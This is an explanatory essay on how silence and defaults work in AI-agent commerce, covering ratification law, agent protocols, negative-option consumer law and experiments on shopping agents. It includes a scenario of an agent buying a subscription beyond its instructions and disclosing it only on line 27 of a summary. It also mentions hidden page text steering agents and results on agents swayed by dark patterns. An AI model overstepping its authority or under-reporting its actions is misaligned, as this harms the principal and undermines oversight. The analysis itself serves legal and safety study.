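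Bridget McCormack, who heads the American Arbitration Association (AAA), and Hoffman argue in *Agentic Commerce Needs Legal Infrastructure—and the Courts Are Coming* (2026) that courts will have to decide disputes like this with doctrines that nobody designed for autonomous agents. According to the AAA's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, they expect the results to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable. The AAA's *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* lists ratification among the new questions for lawyers. The subscription shows why ratification is a poor fit.

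The director may have nothing to ratify, whatever the summary said. Ratification requires someone who acted, or claimed to act, as an agent. If software is only its user's instrument, as the Restatement's comments also treat it, the subscription may already be the firm's own purchase. Toomey would reach a similar result by supposing that people agree in advance to be bound by what a model produces. Hoffman (2026) objects that this describes the easy cases, and that extending it to every real case is only a stipulation. The director agreed to let an agent arrange trips and tidy files, which is hard to read as an agreement about market data.

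If a court applies ratification anyway, by analogy, the vendor has to show what the director knew. Evidence that the director opened the email doesn't prove that the director read line 27, which also left out the one-year term and the refund deadline. Both are probably material. The vendor could argue that the agent knew all of this and that its knowledge counts as the firm's. That argument would be circular for ratification, because an agent always has some record of its own unauthorised act. Every principal would then be treated as knowing what its agent knew, and § 4.06 would protect nobody.

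The vendor's better argument is that the director chose to receive summaries and chose not to read them. This resembles the reasoning behind § 4-406, but a bank statement lists every payment, in a form that the law partly regulates, and a thief usually can't edit it. Here the agent wrote the summary itself, and decided that a $1,900 commitment belonged on line 27 and that "data tools" was an adequate description. A system that has misunderstood its authority may also misjudge what its principal needs to know. *AI Agents are not ready* argues more broadly that AI agents can't fulfil an agent's legal duties of disclosure, loyalty, care and obedience.

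Volume makes it worse, because at 34 items a day the director would receive about 8,500 lines in a working year. Reading each one for ten seconds would take almost 24 hours, which is possible, but checking whether each is accurate would take far longer. Kolt (2026) argues in the *Notre Dame Law Review* that monitoring, one of the usual remedies when agents can't be trusted, might not work for AI agents that act at great speed and scale. A court that treated every unread line as ratified would be relying on monitoring.

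The director probably hasn't ratified the subscription. Her position would be much weaker if she had ignored line 27 after reading it as a separate message headed "I bought a one-year subscription without your approval; you have 14 days to cancel". It would be weaker still if her analysts had used the data for two months after she learned the terms. But even if she didn't ratify the purchase, the firm may not get its money back. If the firm had led the vendor to believe that the agent could buy subscriptions, it may be bound by apparent authority, regardless of what the director read.

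The agent could have avoided most of this. Once it noticed that the purchase was outside its instructions, it should have told her separately and cancelled the subscription on day 13 if she hadn't replied. The firm would have gone without the data for a while, but she could have fixed that with one message once she read her email.

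## How do protocols between agents treat a missing answer?

A protocol is a set of rules for the messages programs exchange. It can specify in advance what a missing answer means, as long as both sides use it. Designers of distributed systems, in which several computers share a job, faced this question decades before AI agents existed, because computers crash and networks lose messages.

### Missing bids, votes and records

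In the Contract Net protocol, which Reid Smith published in 1980, one computer acts as a manager and announces a task, the requirements for a bid and the time when bidding closes. Other eligible computers can then bid, and the manager awards the task to the computer with the best bid.

A computer that hasn't bid by the deadline is out of the bidding and has no obligations. The manager doesn't know whether it was busy, uninterested or broken, and rarely needs to. If nobody bids, the manager can announce the task again. If a bid is lost, the manager misses at most a better offer.

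Distributed databases usually treat a missing vote as a no. For example, a transfer might take $100 from an account on one computer and add it to an account on another, and either both changes must happen or neither. In the usual method, two-phase commit, a coordinator asks each computer whether it is ready. Each one saves its part of the change and votes yes or no. The coordinator commits the transfer if every vote is yes, and aborts it if any vote is no or doesn't arrive in time. A computer that has voted yes but receives no decision can't commit or abort on its own, so it has to ask the coordinator for the outcome.

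The coordinator can't keep records forever, so it needs a rule for answering questions about transfers it has no record of. IBM researchers developed two such rules in the 1980s. Under one of them, presumed abort, no record means the transfer failed. This is safe because the coordinator saves a record of every commit and keeps it until all the computers have acknowledged the result. A computer that is still asking hasn't acknowledged the result, so if the transfer had succeeded, the record would still be there.

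Under presumed commit, no record means the transfer succeeded, so the computers don't have to acknowledge successful transfers, which saves messages. But the coordinator must save a list of the participants before it asks for any votes. If it crashes before deciding, it finds the list when it restarts and aborts the transfer. Without the list, a half-finished transfer would leave no record and would be treated as a success.

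A missing vote doesn't count as a yes under either rule. Presumed commit fills in a forgotten result, which the coordinator could reach only after everyone had voted yes. Even presumed commit doesn't allow the supplier to record its new price as agreed after 24 hours without an answer.

### When a missing message carries information

In *Silence*, Goren and Moses (2018) worked out when one computer can learn something from another's silence. Suppose a smoke sensor must send an alert whenever it detects smoke. If the sensor never fails and its messages always arrive within a second, then a second of silence shows that there was no smoke. If the sensor can crash, silence shows only that either there was no smoke or the sensor has failed.

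More sensors can remove the doubt. If three sensors must each report any smoke and at most two can crash, silence from all three shows that there is no smoke, because at least one was working. Goren and Moses call such a group a silent choir. They proved that, in their model, a computer can learn another's vote only through a chain of messages from it or through a silent choir, whose members must first learn the vote from messages.

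Using silence as a signal can save many messages. With ten computers, of which up to two may crash, one protocol commits a transaction using 11 messages in three rounds. An earlier protocol with equally few messages took 14 rounds, and any protocol that made no use of silence would need at least 18 messages. In the three-round protocol, nine computers still send the tenth an explicit yes, and silence replaces only the announcement that everyone agreed.

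The result also holds only if everyone knows the maximum number of failures and the longest delivery time, and follows a protocol that requires them to report problems. Two firms rarely meet these conditions, and the manufacturer never agreed to report its objections to the supplier. Running three agents wouldn't help much if they all used the same mail server, since one outage would stop messages from all three.

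### Accept, decline, cancel

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects AI agents to tools and data. Its main software kits get close to half a billion downloads a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026). When a server (the tool) needs something from the user, the client (the application that runs the agent) can return one of three replies. "Accept" means the user explicitly approved, "decline" means the user explicitly refused, and "cancel" means the user dismissed the question without choosing.

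"Cancel" covers both a user pressing Escape and a browser failing to load. Grouping them makes sense for deciding what to do next, since the server can ask again later in both cases. But a log that contains only "cancel" doesn't show whether anyone saw the question.

The client may also send nothing. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) explains that in the July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol, a server that needs an answer ends the request with a result meaning "input required". The client then has to send the request again with the answer, but the server must not assume that it will. If a hotel-booking tool asks for approval and gets no answer, it has no open request that a timer could approve by default, so the room stays unbooked.

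Developers still have to choose how long a question stays valid and, where it matters, stop a client from using one approval twice. Forms can also have pre-filled answers. A user who presses "Submit" without changing a pre-filled two-year plan has sent an "accept", which is similar to the ticked box in the JustAnswer case. If a client's developer makes it return "accept" after 60 seconds without a reply, the developer has broken the definition, but the server receives the same message as it would for a real approval.

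An agent can also be the one waiting. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) advises the sender of any request to set a time limit, and to cancel the request and stop waiting when the limit passes. The cancellation may arrive after the server has finished the work, so an agent that orders tape and hears nothing doesn't know whether it has bought any. If the connection broke, the client has to send the request again under a new ID, so the server can't recognise the repeat by its ID. Unless the order has its own number, the manufacturer could get the tape twice.

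A draft of AG-UI, a protocol between agents and the apps through which people use them, distinguishes unanswered questions from refusals. It states that "Omission is not abandonment", so the app must answer every open question or explicitly mark it as abandoned before the work can continue. Once the app determines that a question has expired, it can only mark that question as abandoned. The agent's developer decides how the agent handles abandoned questions.

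### Tasks that wait for input

A2A (Agent2Agent), which Google released in April 2025, is a protocol for agents that give work to other agents, often at different companies. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) describes the nine states a task can have in the version that became final in March 2026. Four states end the task: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. An agent uses "rejected" when it decides not to do the task.

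If the agent needs an answer partway through, it moves the task to "input required". The client answers by sending another message with the same task number. That message can contain ordinary text, so the agent may have to work out whether a reply such as "fine, if it ships by Friday" counts as a yes.

While nobody answers, the task is waiting, and waiting does not count as approval. Agents may delete old conversations under their own policies, which they should document, so a client that answers late may get a "task not found" error. The client gets the same error whether the task expired or finished before the agent deleted it, so it can't tell from the error alone whether the work went ahead.

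A2A also lets an agent send updates to a web address that the client has registered. The client's system must return a success code, which shows only that the update arrived. The sending agent must try at least once and may give up after repeated failures, and updates can arrive twice. Developers must not rely on A2A messages to deliver critical information. A notice that raises a price unless someone objects is critical information, so a supplier that sent one this way would need its own proof of delivery.

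### Signed mandates for payments

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), launched in September 2025, records a user's approval in a signed digital document called a mandate. If the user is present, the agent shows them the final cart and they sign to approve it. If they won't be present, they can sign an intent mandate in advance, which gives the agent standing authority to buy only within limits such as a maximum price and an expiry date.

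Whether a user refuses or is asleep, the cart remains unsigned and there is no authority to charge anyone.

Firms that use AP2 have to decide for themselves whether a hotel 12 kilometres away satisfies "near the fair", and what to tell a merchant whose cart nobody signed. A signature shows that someone with the right key approved the document, but not that they read it.

Coinbase's x402 protocol for small web payments also requires a positive act. The server replies to a request with a price, and the client gets the data only if it asks again with a signed payment. The freight-rate provider in the earlier example could have used the protocol to raise its price without guessing what the agent's calls meant.

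### Consent records that go stale

Proving who made a call doesn't show which terms the caller had accepted. Kadaboina (2026), in *Anumati*, proposes an extension to MCP and A2A for this purpose, the Agent Consent and Adherence Protocol (ACAP). It has three kinds of record:

- A policy document contains the provider's terms as separate clauses that software can process. It has a version number and a hash, a short code computed from the content that changes if the content does.
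- A consent record contains the caller's decision on one version, which can be accepted, rejected or conditional. It must have an entry for every clause, so the caller can't skip one. A conditional record disputes some clauses, and the provider blocks the functions they govern.
- An adherence event records, before each action, the clause the caller checked, its decision to permit, deny or escalate, and its reason.

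Suppose the freight-rate provider had used ACAP and published a new version of its terms that set the price at 3 cents. If the manufacturer's consent record was valid only until the next version, the record would have become stale, and the provider would have blocked further calls until the agent sent a new one. Kadaboina leaves open whether there should be a grace period, for example to finish tasks already under way.

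ACAP can also require the provider's permission for each action, in which case a caller that gets no reply must not act. In the other mode, the caller records its own decision and goes ahead without waiting.

Kadaboina tested the design with a model checker, a program that explores every sequence of steps a simplified system can take. The test covered three changes of policy, two changes to the caller's software and four adherence events for each consent. All nine properties held, including that no call happened without a consent record, that the caller never permitted an action under a clause it disputed, and that a stale record eventually led to a new one.

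The word "eventually" depends on any step that remains possible happening at some point, which may not hold if an agent crashes. The consent property is also weaker than it sounds because, as Kadaboina words it, a call needs only one accepted or conditional record somewhere in the history, and a record for last year's terms would satisfy that. The rule that blocks calls after a new version protects the caller more than this property does.

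Model checking can't show that the agent understood anything. The caller fills in the field in each consent record entry for whether it understood the clause, so a program that writes "true" every time would pass. The provider also can't verify the caller's description of its model and settings. In Kadaboina's demonstration, a Gemini model filled in the entries, and a second run on the same document could have produced different ones.

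Kadaboina had earlier built a similar system for human users, whose median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds. An agent can accept terms just as thoughtlessly and much faster, while leaving a record that includes a paragraph of reasoning. The record also doesn't show that the principal authorized the agent to accept those terms.

### Payment on proof

Sometimes the missing answer is a client's approval of finished work. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to pay without that approval. In its example, a family hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. Before the work starts, the family deposits €300 with the Airlock, a program that both sides have inspected. The agent must then attach to every action a proof that the action complies with the contract, which includes a travel budget of €2,000. The Airlock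 checks each proof and blocks any action whose proof fails.

Once the agency's agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa granted, the Airlock pays the agency without asking the family. If the visa office refuses, or 30 days pass first, the family gets its €300 back. The family gave its approval when it signed the contract, so its silence at the end has no effect. If the agent finishes the work but crashes before proving it, the agency presumably loses its fee when the contract expires, because missing proof leads to a refund.

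This is better than treating work as accepted when a client doesn't complain within, for example, ten days, because nobody has to guess why the client was quiet. But it only works for goals the parties can define precisely. Hotel quality is rated by a model and prompt that both sides chose at the start, and a 7 out of 10 is enough even if the family hates the room. The proof also relies on accurate reports from the booking system and the visa office.

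### An exchange that survives a lost message

A price increase is harder to handle this way, because nobody can prove that the manufacturer wants to pay more. The two firms can still agree on messages that keep a lost refusal from looking like acceptance. Suppose their supply contract requires the exchange below, and the supplier proposes raising the price of a pallet from $10.00 to $10.80.

| Message | What it records | If it gets lost |
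|---|---|---|
| Proposal, Monday 9 a.m. | Number P-118, the new price, the deadline (Thursday 5 p.m.) and the meaning of silence: the old price stays | The supplier gets no receipt and sends P-118 again |
| Receipt | P-118, the time it arrived, the same price, deadline and meaning of silence, and the person who will decide | The supplier sends P-118 again, and the manufacturer's agent recognises the number and repeats the receipt |
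| Answer | P-118, a yes or a no, and who authorised it | The manufacturer's agent gets no acknowledgement and sends the answer again |
| Result, Thursday 5 p.m. | The price that applies, and whether the reason is a yes, a no or no answer | The manufacturer's agent asks for it |

On Wednesday the purchasing director rejects the supplier's price increase of 80 cents a pallet, but an expired password stops her agent from sending the answer. The supplier has a receipt but no answer, so on Thursday it records "no answer, old price stays", which leaves the price the same as if the refusal had arrived. If she had accepted and that message had been lost, the supplier would go without the increase until her agent saw the result and resent the acceptance.

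Now suppose the firms had agreed that silence means the new price applies. The supplier should treat a missed deadline as agreement only if it has a receipt for the notice, since otherwise the notice may never have arrived. But even with a receipt, a refusal that gets lost would look like a yes, because the supplier can't distinguish it from silence.

The exchange still gives the manufacturer a chance to correct the mistake. Its agent has received no acknowledgement of the refusal, and a result of "no answer, new price applies" contradicts the agent's log. The contract could allow a day after the result for corrections. But the expired password would block the correction too, and the result can get lost like any other message.

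Adding more confirmations doesn't remove the problem, because the last one can always get lost. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem, in which no fixed number of messages over an unreliable connection can make both sides certain that they agree. The firms could forbid the supplier to charge the new price until the manufacturer's agent has acknowledged the result. That would stop a lost message from raising the price, but silence would no longer be enough for the increase to take effect.

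## Which sales that treat silence as a yes does consumer law restrict?

Consumer law restricts negative options, which are sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence or failure to cancel as consent to be charged. Legislators restricted these sales because few consumers can negotiate with the companies that sell them subscriptions, whereas two firms can agree on what silence means. Most of these laws still allow silence to count as consent, but they regulate how the customer first agrees and how easily they can cancel.

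The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, received at least 33 complaints a day about these sales in late 2020 and more than 90 a day in 2025, according to its *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026).

### What forgetful customers are worth

Suppose 1,000 people start a free trial of a photo editor that costs $15 a month afterwards, and 300 of them want to keep it. Of the other 700, 500 cancel in time and 200 forget. If each of those 200 has a one-in-four chance of noticing and cancelling after each charge, they pay for four months on average, and the company earns 200 × 4 × $15 = $12,000 from them. (All the figures in this example and the next three are invented.) The company would earn none of this if it had to get a yes when the trial ended. It might also lose a few of the 300, because people sometimes forget to accept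 even things they want.

The price can be much higher after the trial. *Explaining negative option billing* (Rijo, 2026) reports the FTC's allegation that JustAnswer, the company with the ticked box, advertised access for a few dollars and charged up to $125 a month.

Automatic renewal earns money from people who once wanted the product. If 50 people no longer use a $120 yearly subscription but miss the renewal date, the seller makes $6,000. They also have only one chance a year to notice the charge on a card statement.

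A customer who buys a pre-ticked extra overlooks it while buying something else. If 5% of an airline's customers would tick a box for $8 insurance, but 30% leave it ticked when the airline has pre-ticked it, pre-ticking adds $20,000 to the revenue from 10,000 bookings.

Sellers who send goods that nobody ordered rely on recipients thinking they have to pay. A publisher that spends $3 each on 10,000 books and mails them with $20 invoices covers its costs if 15% of the recipients pay.

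### The American rules and the Amazon settlement

The U.S. Code's *Mailing of unordered merchandise*, which Congress passed in 1970, lets recipients treat merchandise as a gift if the seller mailed it without their "prior expressed request or consent". Under this law, the man who gave his wife a Shakespeare he hadn't requested would owe nothing if the book had come by mail, and the seller could not send him a bill.

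The main federal statute on online subscriptions is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It requires sellers to disclose all material terms clearly before taking a customer's billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop recurring charges.

ROSCA also bans a practice that a Senate committee had investigated. Rijo explains that some companies signed shoppers up for membership clubs just after they had bought something else, using card numbers passed on by the first shop. The first shop may no longer pass on those numbers, and the club must get the full card number from the customer, who must also take a further step to show consent.

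The biggest settlement under ROSCA came in September 2025, when Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion over Prime, its membership programme. The FTC alleged that Amazon had used confusing screens to enrol people without their knowledge and had deliberately made cancelling difficult. The settlement includes a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds for an estimated 35 million customers, or about $43 each on average. Amazon also has to provide a clear button for declining Prime, replacing one that said "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Eight days before the settlement, a judge had ruled against Amazon on some of the ROSCA claims, though a spokesman told Smith (2025) that the company had always followed the law.

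The settlement still lets Amazon renew Prime when a member does nothing. It only makes that silence somewhat better evidence of agreement, because a member who knowingly joined and could easily have left is more likely to want another month.

In October 2024, the FTC tried to extend similar duties to negative options in every medium with its "click to cancel" rule, which required cancelling to be as easy as signing up. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on July 8, 2025, six days before companies had to comply. The court ruled on procedural grounds, finding that the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires for rules with large economic effects.

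The ruling brought back the FTC's 1973 rule, which covers only plans such as book clubs that ship each selection unless the member declines it. FTC staff had estimated that this rule applied to just 25 sellers. In March 2026 the FTC asked for comments on replacing it. After this first step, the agency may propose a new rule or do nothing, as Inside Privacy (2026) explains. Some local governments have adopted their own rules. TechSpot's *New York City's click-to-cancel rule takes effect* (2026) reports that the city's rule took effect on October 1.

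Card companies have rules too. Since 2020, Visa has required merchants to send customers a cancellation link at least seven days before the first charge after a trial. If they read the email, that would help many of the 200 people who forgot about the photo editor.

### Europe's rules on boxes and trials

Under Article 27 of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive, a consumer who receives unsolicited goods or services doesn't have to pay for them, and not responding doesn't count as consent. Under Article 22, a trader needs the consumer's express consent to any payment on top of the main price. If the trader instead relied on a default that the consumer had to reject, such as a pre-ticked box, the consumer gets the extra payment back.

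EU data protection law has a similar rule. Under Recital 32 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count as consent. In *Planet49* (2019), the EU's highest court applied this approach to a German company whose online prize draw had a pre-ticked box allowing cookies, small files that can track what people do online. The court reasoned that a box left ticked does not show whether the person agreed, since they may not have read the text or even noticed the box.

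Neither the directive nor *Planet49* prevents a free trial from turning into a paid plan, because the customer agreed to the later charges when the trial started. Customers have 14 days to withdraw from an online subscription, but Inside Privacy points out that this period begins with the contract, even if the contract starts with a free trial. With a 30-day trial, the right usually expires more than two weeks before the first charge. In a 2023 case about Sofatutor, a learning website, the EU's highest court confirmed that the customer gets only one withdrawal period, unless the seller failed to make clear at the start that the trial would become a paid plan.

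On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act that would change this. According to *EU proposal would require consent* (Nordqvist, 2026), Article 20 would require a seller to remind the customer before the trial ends and get their active acceptance of the paid plan. The photo company would then lose the $12,000. Separate articles of the act cover reminders for automatic extensions, which suggests that silence could still renew a subscription someone already pays for.

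The EU's Digital Fairness Act isn't law yet. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and member states' governments still have to take positions, and that the act would apply 12 months after entering into force. For widespread infringements, the Commission could fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

### Britain's unfinished reform

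The UK kept the EU's approach to pre-ticked boxes after Brexit. Under regulations from 2013, a trader can't charge for an extra if it inferred consent from the customer's failure to change a default option.

Parliament passed new rules on subscriptions in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Sellers will have to send reminders, including one before a free trial ends, and make it easy to cancel. Customers will get a second 14-day period to cancel when a free trial becomes a paid plan or a contract renews for a year or more. Under this approach, which differs from the Commission's, the customer's silence still starts the paid plan, but they can cancel it after the first charge has appeared on their card.

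The subscription rules apply only once ministers bring them into force, which the government first planned for spring 2026 and then postponed to autumn 2026 at the earliest. Until then, a British customer who forgets to end a trial has to rely mainly on the older rules about information, unfair terms and the original right to cancel.

### Pensions and insurance

Some default-accept arrangements are useful enough that governments allow or even require them. Greenberg Traurig's *FTC Seeks Comment on Potential Updates to Negative Option Rule* (2026) quotes Christopher Mufarrige, the head of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, defending negative options for "lowering transaction costs and ensuring consumers receive uninterrupted service". Uninterrupted service matters much more for home insurance than for photo-editing software. A homeowner who forgets to renew could lose an uninsured house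 in a fire, while one who renews by mistake usually loses part of a premium.

British law requires employers to enrol most workers in a pension. Workers have a month to opt out and get their contributions back, and employers may not pressure them to opt out. Every three years, the employer must re-enrol most of those who have left the scheme.

In 2001, the economists Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea studied a similar policy at a large US company. About 86% of employees hired under automatic enrolment took part in the pension plan, compared with about 49% of those hired in the year before automatic enrolment began. But most of the new participants kept the company's default contribution rate and investment fund, which few earlier employees had chosen. So the high participation doesn't prove that people had thought about their pensions and agreed.

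The case for automatic pension enrolment rests on its results and on who pays for a mistake. British employers generally have to contribute when a worker stays enrolled, so they don't gain from the worker's inattention. Insurers do gain from inattentive customers, and for years British insurers charged loyal customers more than new ones. Since 2022 the financial regulator has banned home and motor insurers from quoting renewing customers more than equivalent new customers. Insurers must also show last year's premium on the renewal notice and let customers stop automatic renewal easily. A homeowner who forgets about a renewal still stays covered, and now loses much less money by forgetting.

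### When an agent starts the trial

Suppose a man asks his AI agent to improve his holiday photos. On March 1, the agent uses his stored card to start a 30-day trial of a photo editor. He first learns of the trial when he sees a $15 charge on March 31.

In the United States, the agent's click may have made a contract, but ROSCA separately requires the consumer's express informed consent to the charge. If the man told his agent it could start trials that later cost up to $20 a month, he arguably gave that consent in advance, but if he only asked for better photos, he didn't know there was anything to consent to. As with the shop's tick box, the company has a stronger case if it couldn't tell that its visitor was an agent, because otherwise it could have emailed the man before charging him.

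Agents also undo some of the protection that ROSCA gives shoppers by making them repeat steps. Retyping a card number gives a shopper a moment to realise that they are buying something else, but an agent with a stored card can enter the number and tick the extra box in under a second.

The Commission's proposal has the same weakness. If the agent reads the man's email and accepts the paid plan as soon as the reminder arrives, the company gets its active acceptance without the man deciding anything. Legal scholars who study "machine customers" (software that buys things for people) have noticed a broader version of this problem. EU consumer law mainly protects people around the moment of the contract, but people who use an agent make the important choices earlier, when they set its spending limits and preferences.

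Europe's 14-day withdrawal period runs from the contract, whatever anyone knows, so the agent's knowledge probably doesn't start it. The man's right to withdraw therefore normally ends on March 15. If the company never told him about the right, though, he gets up to another 12 months. The dispute would then be over whether telling only the agent counts as telling him. It probably should count if the company used an address he had chosen for such messages, even if the agent archived the email. A line in a data feed that only software reads is a poor substitute for such an email. The planned British rule would help him more, because it would give him a second withdrawal period starting when the trial became a paid plan.

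Sellers could reduce the risk by sending renewal notices to both the agent and the customer. Agents also need limits. An agent that cancels unused photo software without asking helps its user, but it shouldn't let home insurance lapse when the user doesn't answer.

### Ticked boxes and the user's rights

If the agent buys a flight and leaves a ticked insurance box alone, European law fairly clearly favours the man. He should get the cost of the insurance back, because Article 22 applies when the trader used a default that the consumer had to reject. This should hold even if the agent's log records that it noticed the box, because leaving the box ticked isn't express consent. It should also hold if the airline sells through a programming interface that adds insurance unless the agent's order excludes it. If the box was empty and the agent ticked it, the dispute is again about the agent's authority.

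The American rule on unordered goods is harder to apply to an AI agent. If the agent requests a sample that the man never wanted, the sender will say that the man ordered it, and the result depends on whether the agent's request counts as his.

The man is still a consumer when he buys through software, because EU law defines a consumer by the purpose of the purchase. The packaging manufacturer gets little of this protection and relies mostly on the ordinary rules about silence between businesses. Rodriguez de las Heras (2025) lists principles for automated decisions that also support protecting the man: automation shouldn't limit anyone's exercise of their rights, and the operator of the system should bear its risks. The second principle is harder to apply to a shopping agent, because either the man or the developer could be the operator.

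The European Law Institute's *ELI Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants for Consumer Contracts* address agents like his more specifically. They set requirements for how developers design an assistant and give the consumer rights after a contract is made. Under Article 23, a business may not design its website or app in a way that is likely to seriously impair an assistant's ability to do its job. That would cover hidden text instructing an agent to choose the yearly plan, which the older rules on ticked boxes don't obviously cover. The model rules bind nobody unless a legislature adopts them or parties write them into a contract.

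Regulators have started to consider agents but have settled little. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) includes AI agents acting for people among the subjects of the Commission's proposal. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), published the same day as the proposal, left open whether it would protect consumers well where agents are involved. In its March notice, the FTC asked whether third parties enrol consumers or cancel for them, and how this affects informed consent. Its examples were mostly companies that work for sellers, but the question also applies to an agent that works for the buyer.

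An agent that remembers every trial could eliminate the $12,000 the photo company earns from forgetful customers, which gives the company a reason to block agents from its cancellation page. The European Law Institute's rules include a "no barrier" principle, under which traders generally couldn't use contract terms or technical obstacles to stop consumers from using an assistant. Exceptions would include enforcing a limit on how many concert tickets one person can buy. Without such a rule, a company could let agents sign up freely but require a test that only humans can pass before anyone can cancel. Amazon's settlement arguably forbids this for Prime, because members must be able to cancel by the same method they used to join, but it doesn't bind other companies.

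## How do AI agents behave when the default is yes?

In most experiments so far, AI agents have usually left pre-ticked boxes ticked, even though an agent can read every box on a page before it pays and so might seem better than a hurried person at refusing things its user doesn't want. Only some of these experiments measure what happens when an agent does nothing. Others measure how far a label or page layout sways an agent that has to make an active choice.

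### Options that stay selected unless the agent changes them

The most direct test is by Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*. They sent 3,600 agents, running on six models, to a simulated online grocery shop to buy six products for a meal with friends, choosing between two options for each product. In one version of the shop, one option was preselected and stayed selected unless the agent switched. The researchers varied which option was preselected, so agents that ignored the preselection would have ended up with that option half the time.

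Agents kept the preselected option about 92% of the time with reasoning turned off and 86% with reasoning set to high. So even among agents that reasoned at length, the preselection changed roughly 36 choices in every 100. The models differed a lot:

| Model | Kept the default, no reasoning | Kept the default, high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
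| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |

With high reasoning, Gemini 3.5 Flash chose the preselected product no more often than chance, so an agent can ignore a default. Keeping the default wasn't a mistake in this test, because the user hadn't stated a preference between the products. But the instructions asked each agent to learn about the products and select the one it preferred. The final orders mostly reflected which coffee the shop had preselected, so they would have given a seller poor evidence of which coffee the agents preferred.

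A default is easier to call a mistake when it adds a cost the user never asked for. In *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025) added manipulative features to 55 real shopping websites and compared five agents with 29 people. One feature was a preselected extra, such as a subscription at $99.99 a year. People avoided it 44% of the time, and the agents between 13% and 37%. None of the differences between people and individual agents was statistically significant, so the safer conclusion is that both usually left the extra in place.

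Newer models seem to do better when the user's request is precise. In *CAVEAT*, Li, Epperson and colleagues (2026) gave agents shopping tasks with exactly one right answer, such as the cheapest laptop that meets certain requirements. GPT-5.6 Sol on low reasoning bought the right product in all 60 attempts in a neutral shop, and in 54 of 60 when the shop preselected or favoured add-ons, bundles and upgrades. The six failures may understate the problem, because an unwanted extra might not have counted as a failure if it broke none of the user's requirements.

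### Do agents refuse more reliably than people?

There is little evidence that AI agents avoid manipulative designs better than people do. Across all nine kinds that Guo and colleagues tested, people avoided them 67.5% of the time and the agents between 62% and 68%. Agents that received the page's code as well as a screenshot closed pop-up ads 93% to 100% of the time, compared with 86% for people, perhaps because the code revealed a close button that was hard to see. But two of these agents were worse than people at spotting ads disguised as ordinary buttons. Their software had sometimes outlined the button but left out the small word "Advertisement" above it.

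*DECEPTICON* (2025) reports a much bigger gap, with manipulative designs working in 31% to 33% of tasks for its 200 human participants and in more than 70% for agents. In *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025), the two most susceptible agents, at 72% and 69%, were also among the best at finishing their tasks. A less capable agent can look cautious only because it fails to reach the checkout.

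Some tests that mention defaults don't measure inaction. *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2025) used a game in which players choose a basket of prizes and one basket is labelled "default". Players have to accept or decline that basket, so the game measures how much the label influences their choice. People chose the labelled basket 88% of the time. GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it almost every time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were close to the human rate.

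The game also showed that a default can help, though the models tested are now old. The labelled basket had the most prizes, and GPT-4o mini's average score rose from 143 points without the label to 180 with it. A model that chooses poorly benefits from a default set by someone who wants it to do well, but a seller may set the default for other reasons.

In a later experiment, described in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), Cherep, Ma and colleagues had agents running on 17 models choose between two products, with neither preselected. Labels such as "best seller" moved people's choices by about 10 percentage points, and product order moved them by 4. Agents' choices moved by as much as 90 points, depending on the model and the cue. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) describes a similar test of active choice, in which an agent picks from a page of search results while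 researchers vary the platform's tags and the products' features.

It isn't clear that more reasoning solves the problem. In *DECEPTICON*, manipulative designs worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more. Li and colleagues found the opposite with newer models. With eight kinds of steering turned on at once, GPT-5 never bought the right product, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did 52% of the time on low reasoning and 90% on high. The study had no human comparison group, so the 90% doesn't show that an agent does better than a careful shopper. Halimeh and colleagues found that reasoning weakened the effect of defaults but made agents slightly more likely to pick a product labelled as having the highest customer satisfaction.

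None of these experiments tested whether agents remember to refuse by a deadline, where they should have the biggest advantage. An agent with a working calendar won't forget that a trial ends on day 30, but it could still misread the cancellation page, and the experiments give some reason to worry about that.

### The first acceptable offer

Agents also tend to take what they see first. In one test by Li and colleagues, moving an inferior product to a sponsored slot near the top of the results raised its purchases from 0 to 48 in 60 attempts. Before the move, agents had looked at the product in 45 of 60 attempts without buying it, so visibility alone doesn't explain the change.

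The effect was stronger in a shop with 2,112 products on 88 pages of results. GPT-5.6 Sol on high reasoning bought the best product 90% of the time when the shop was neutral. With steering turned on, it never bought the best product in 50 attempts. Each time, it stopped on the first page and bought something acceptable.

Settling for whatever the other side presents, without looking further, resembles accepting a default, although the agent still has to place an order. In a negotiation between agents, the same habit would favour whichever seller made the first tolerable proposal, but this is an inference from a shopping test.

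The habit can be partly fixed. The researchers had the agent write down the user's requirements in a fixed form before it started browsing, and gave it a tool for checking whether its search was complete. This raised the success rate in the large shop from 0% to 80%. Putting much the same advice in the agent's instructions raised it only to 13%, so telling an agent to be careful is a poor substitute for building in a check. The fix also made the agent take about 2.6 times as long in the smaller shop.

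### When the seller doesn't state the full price

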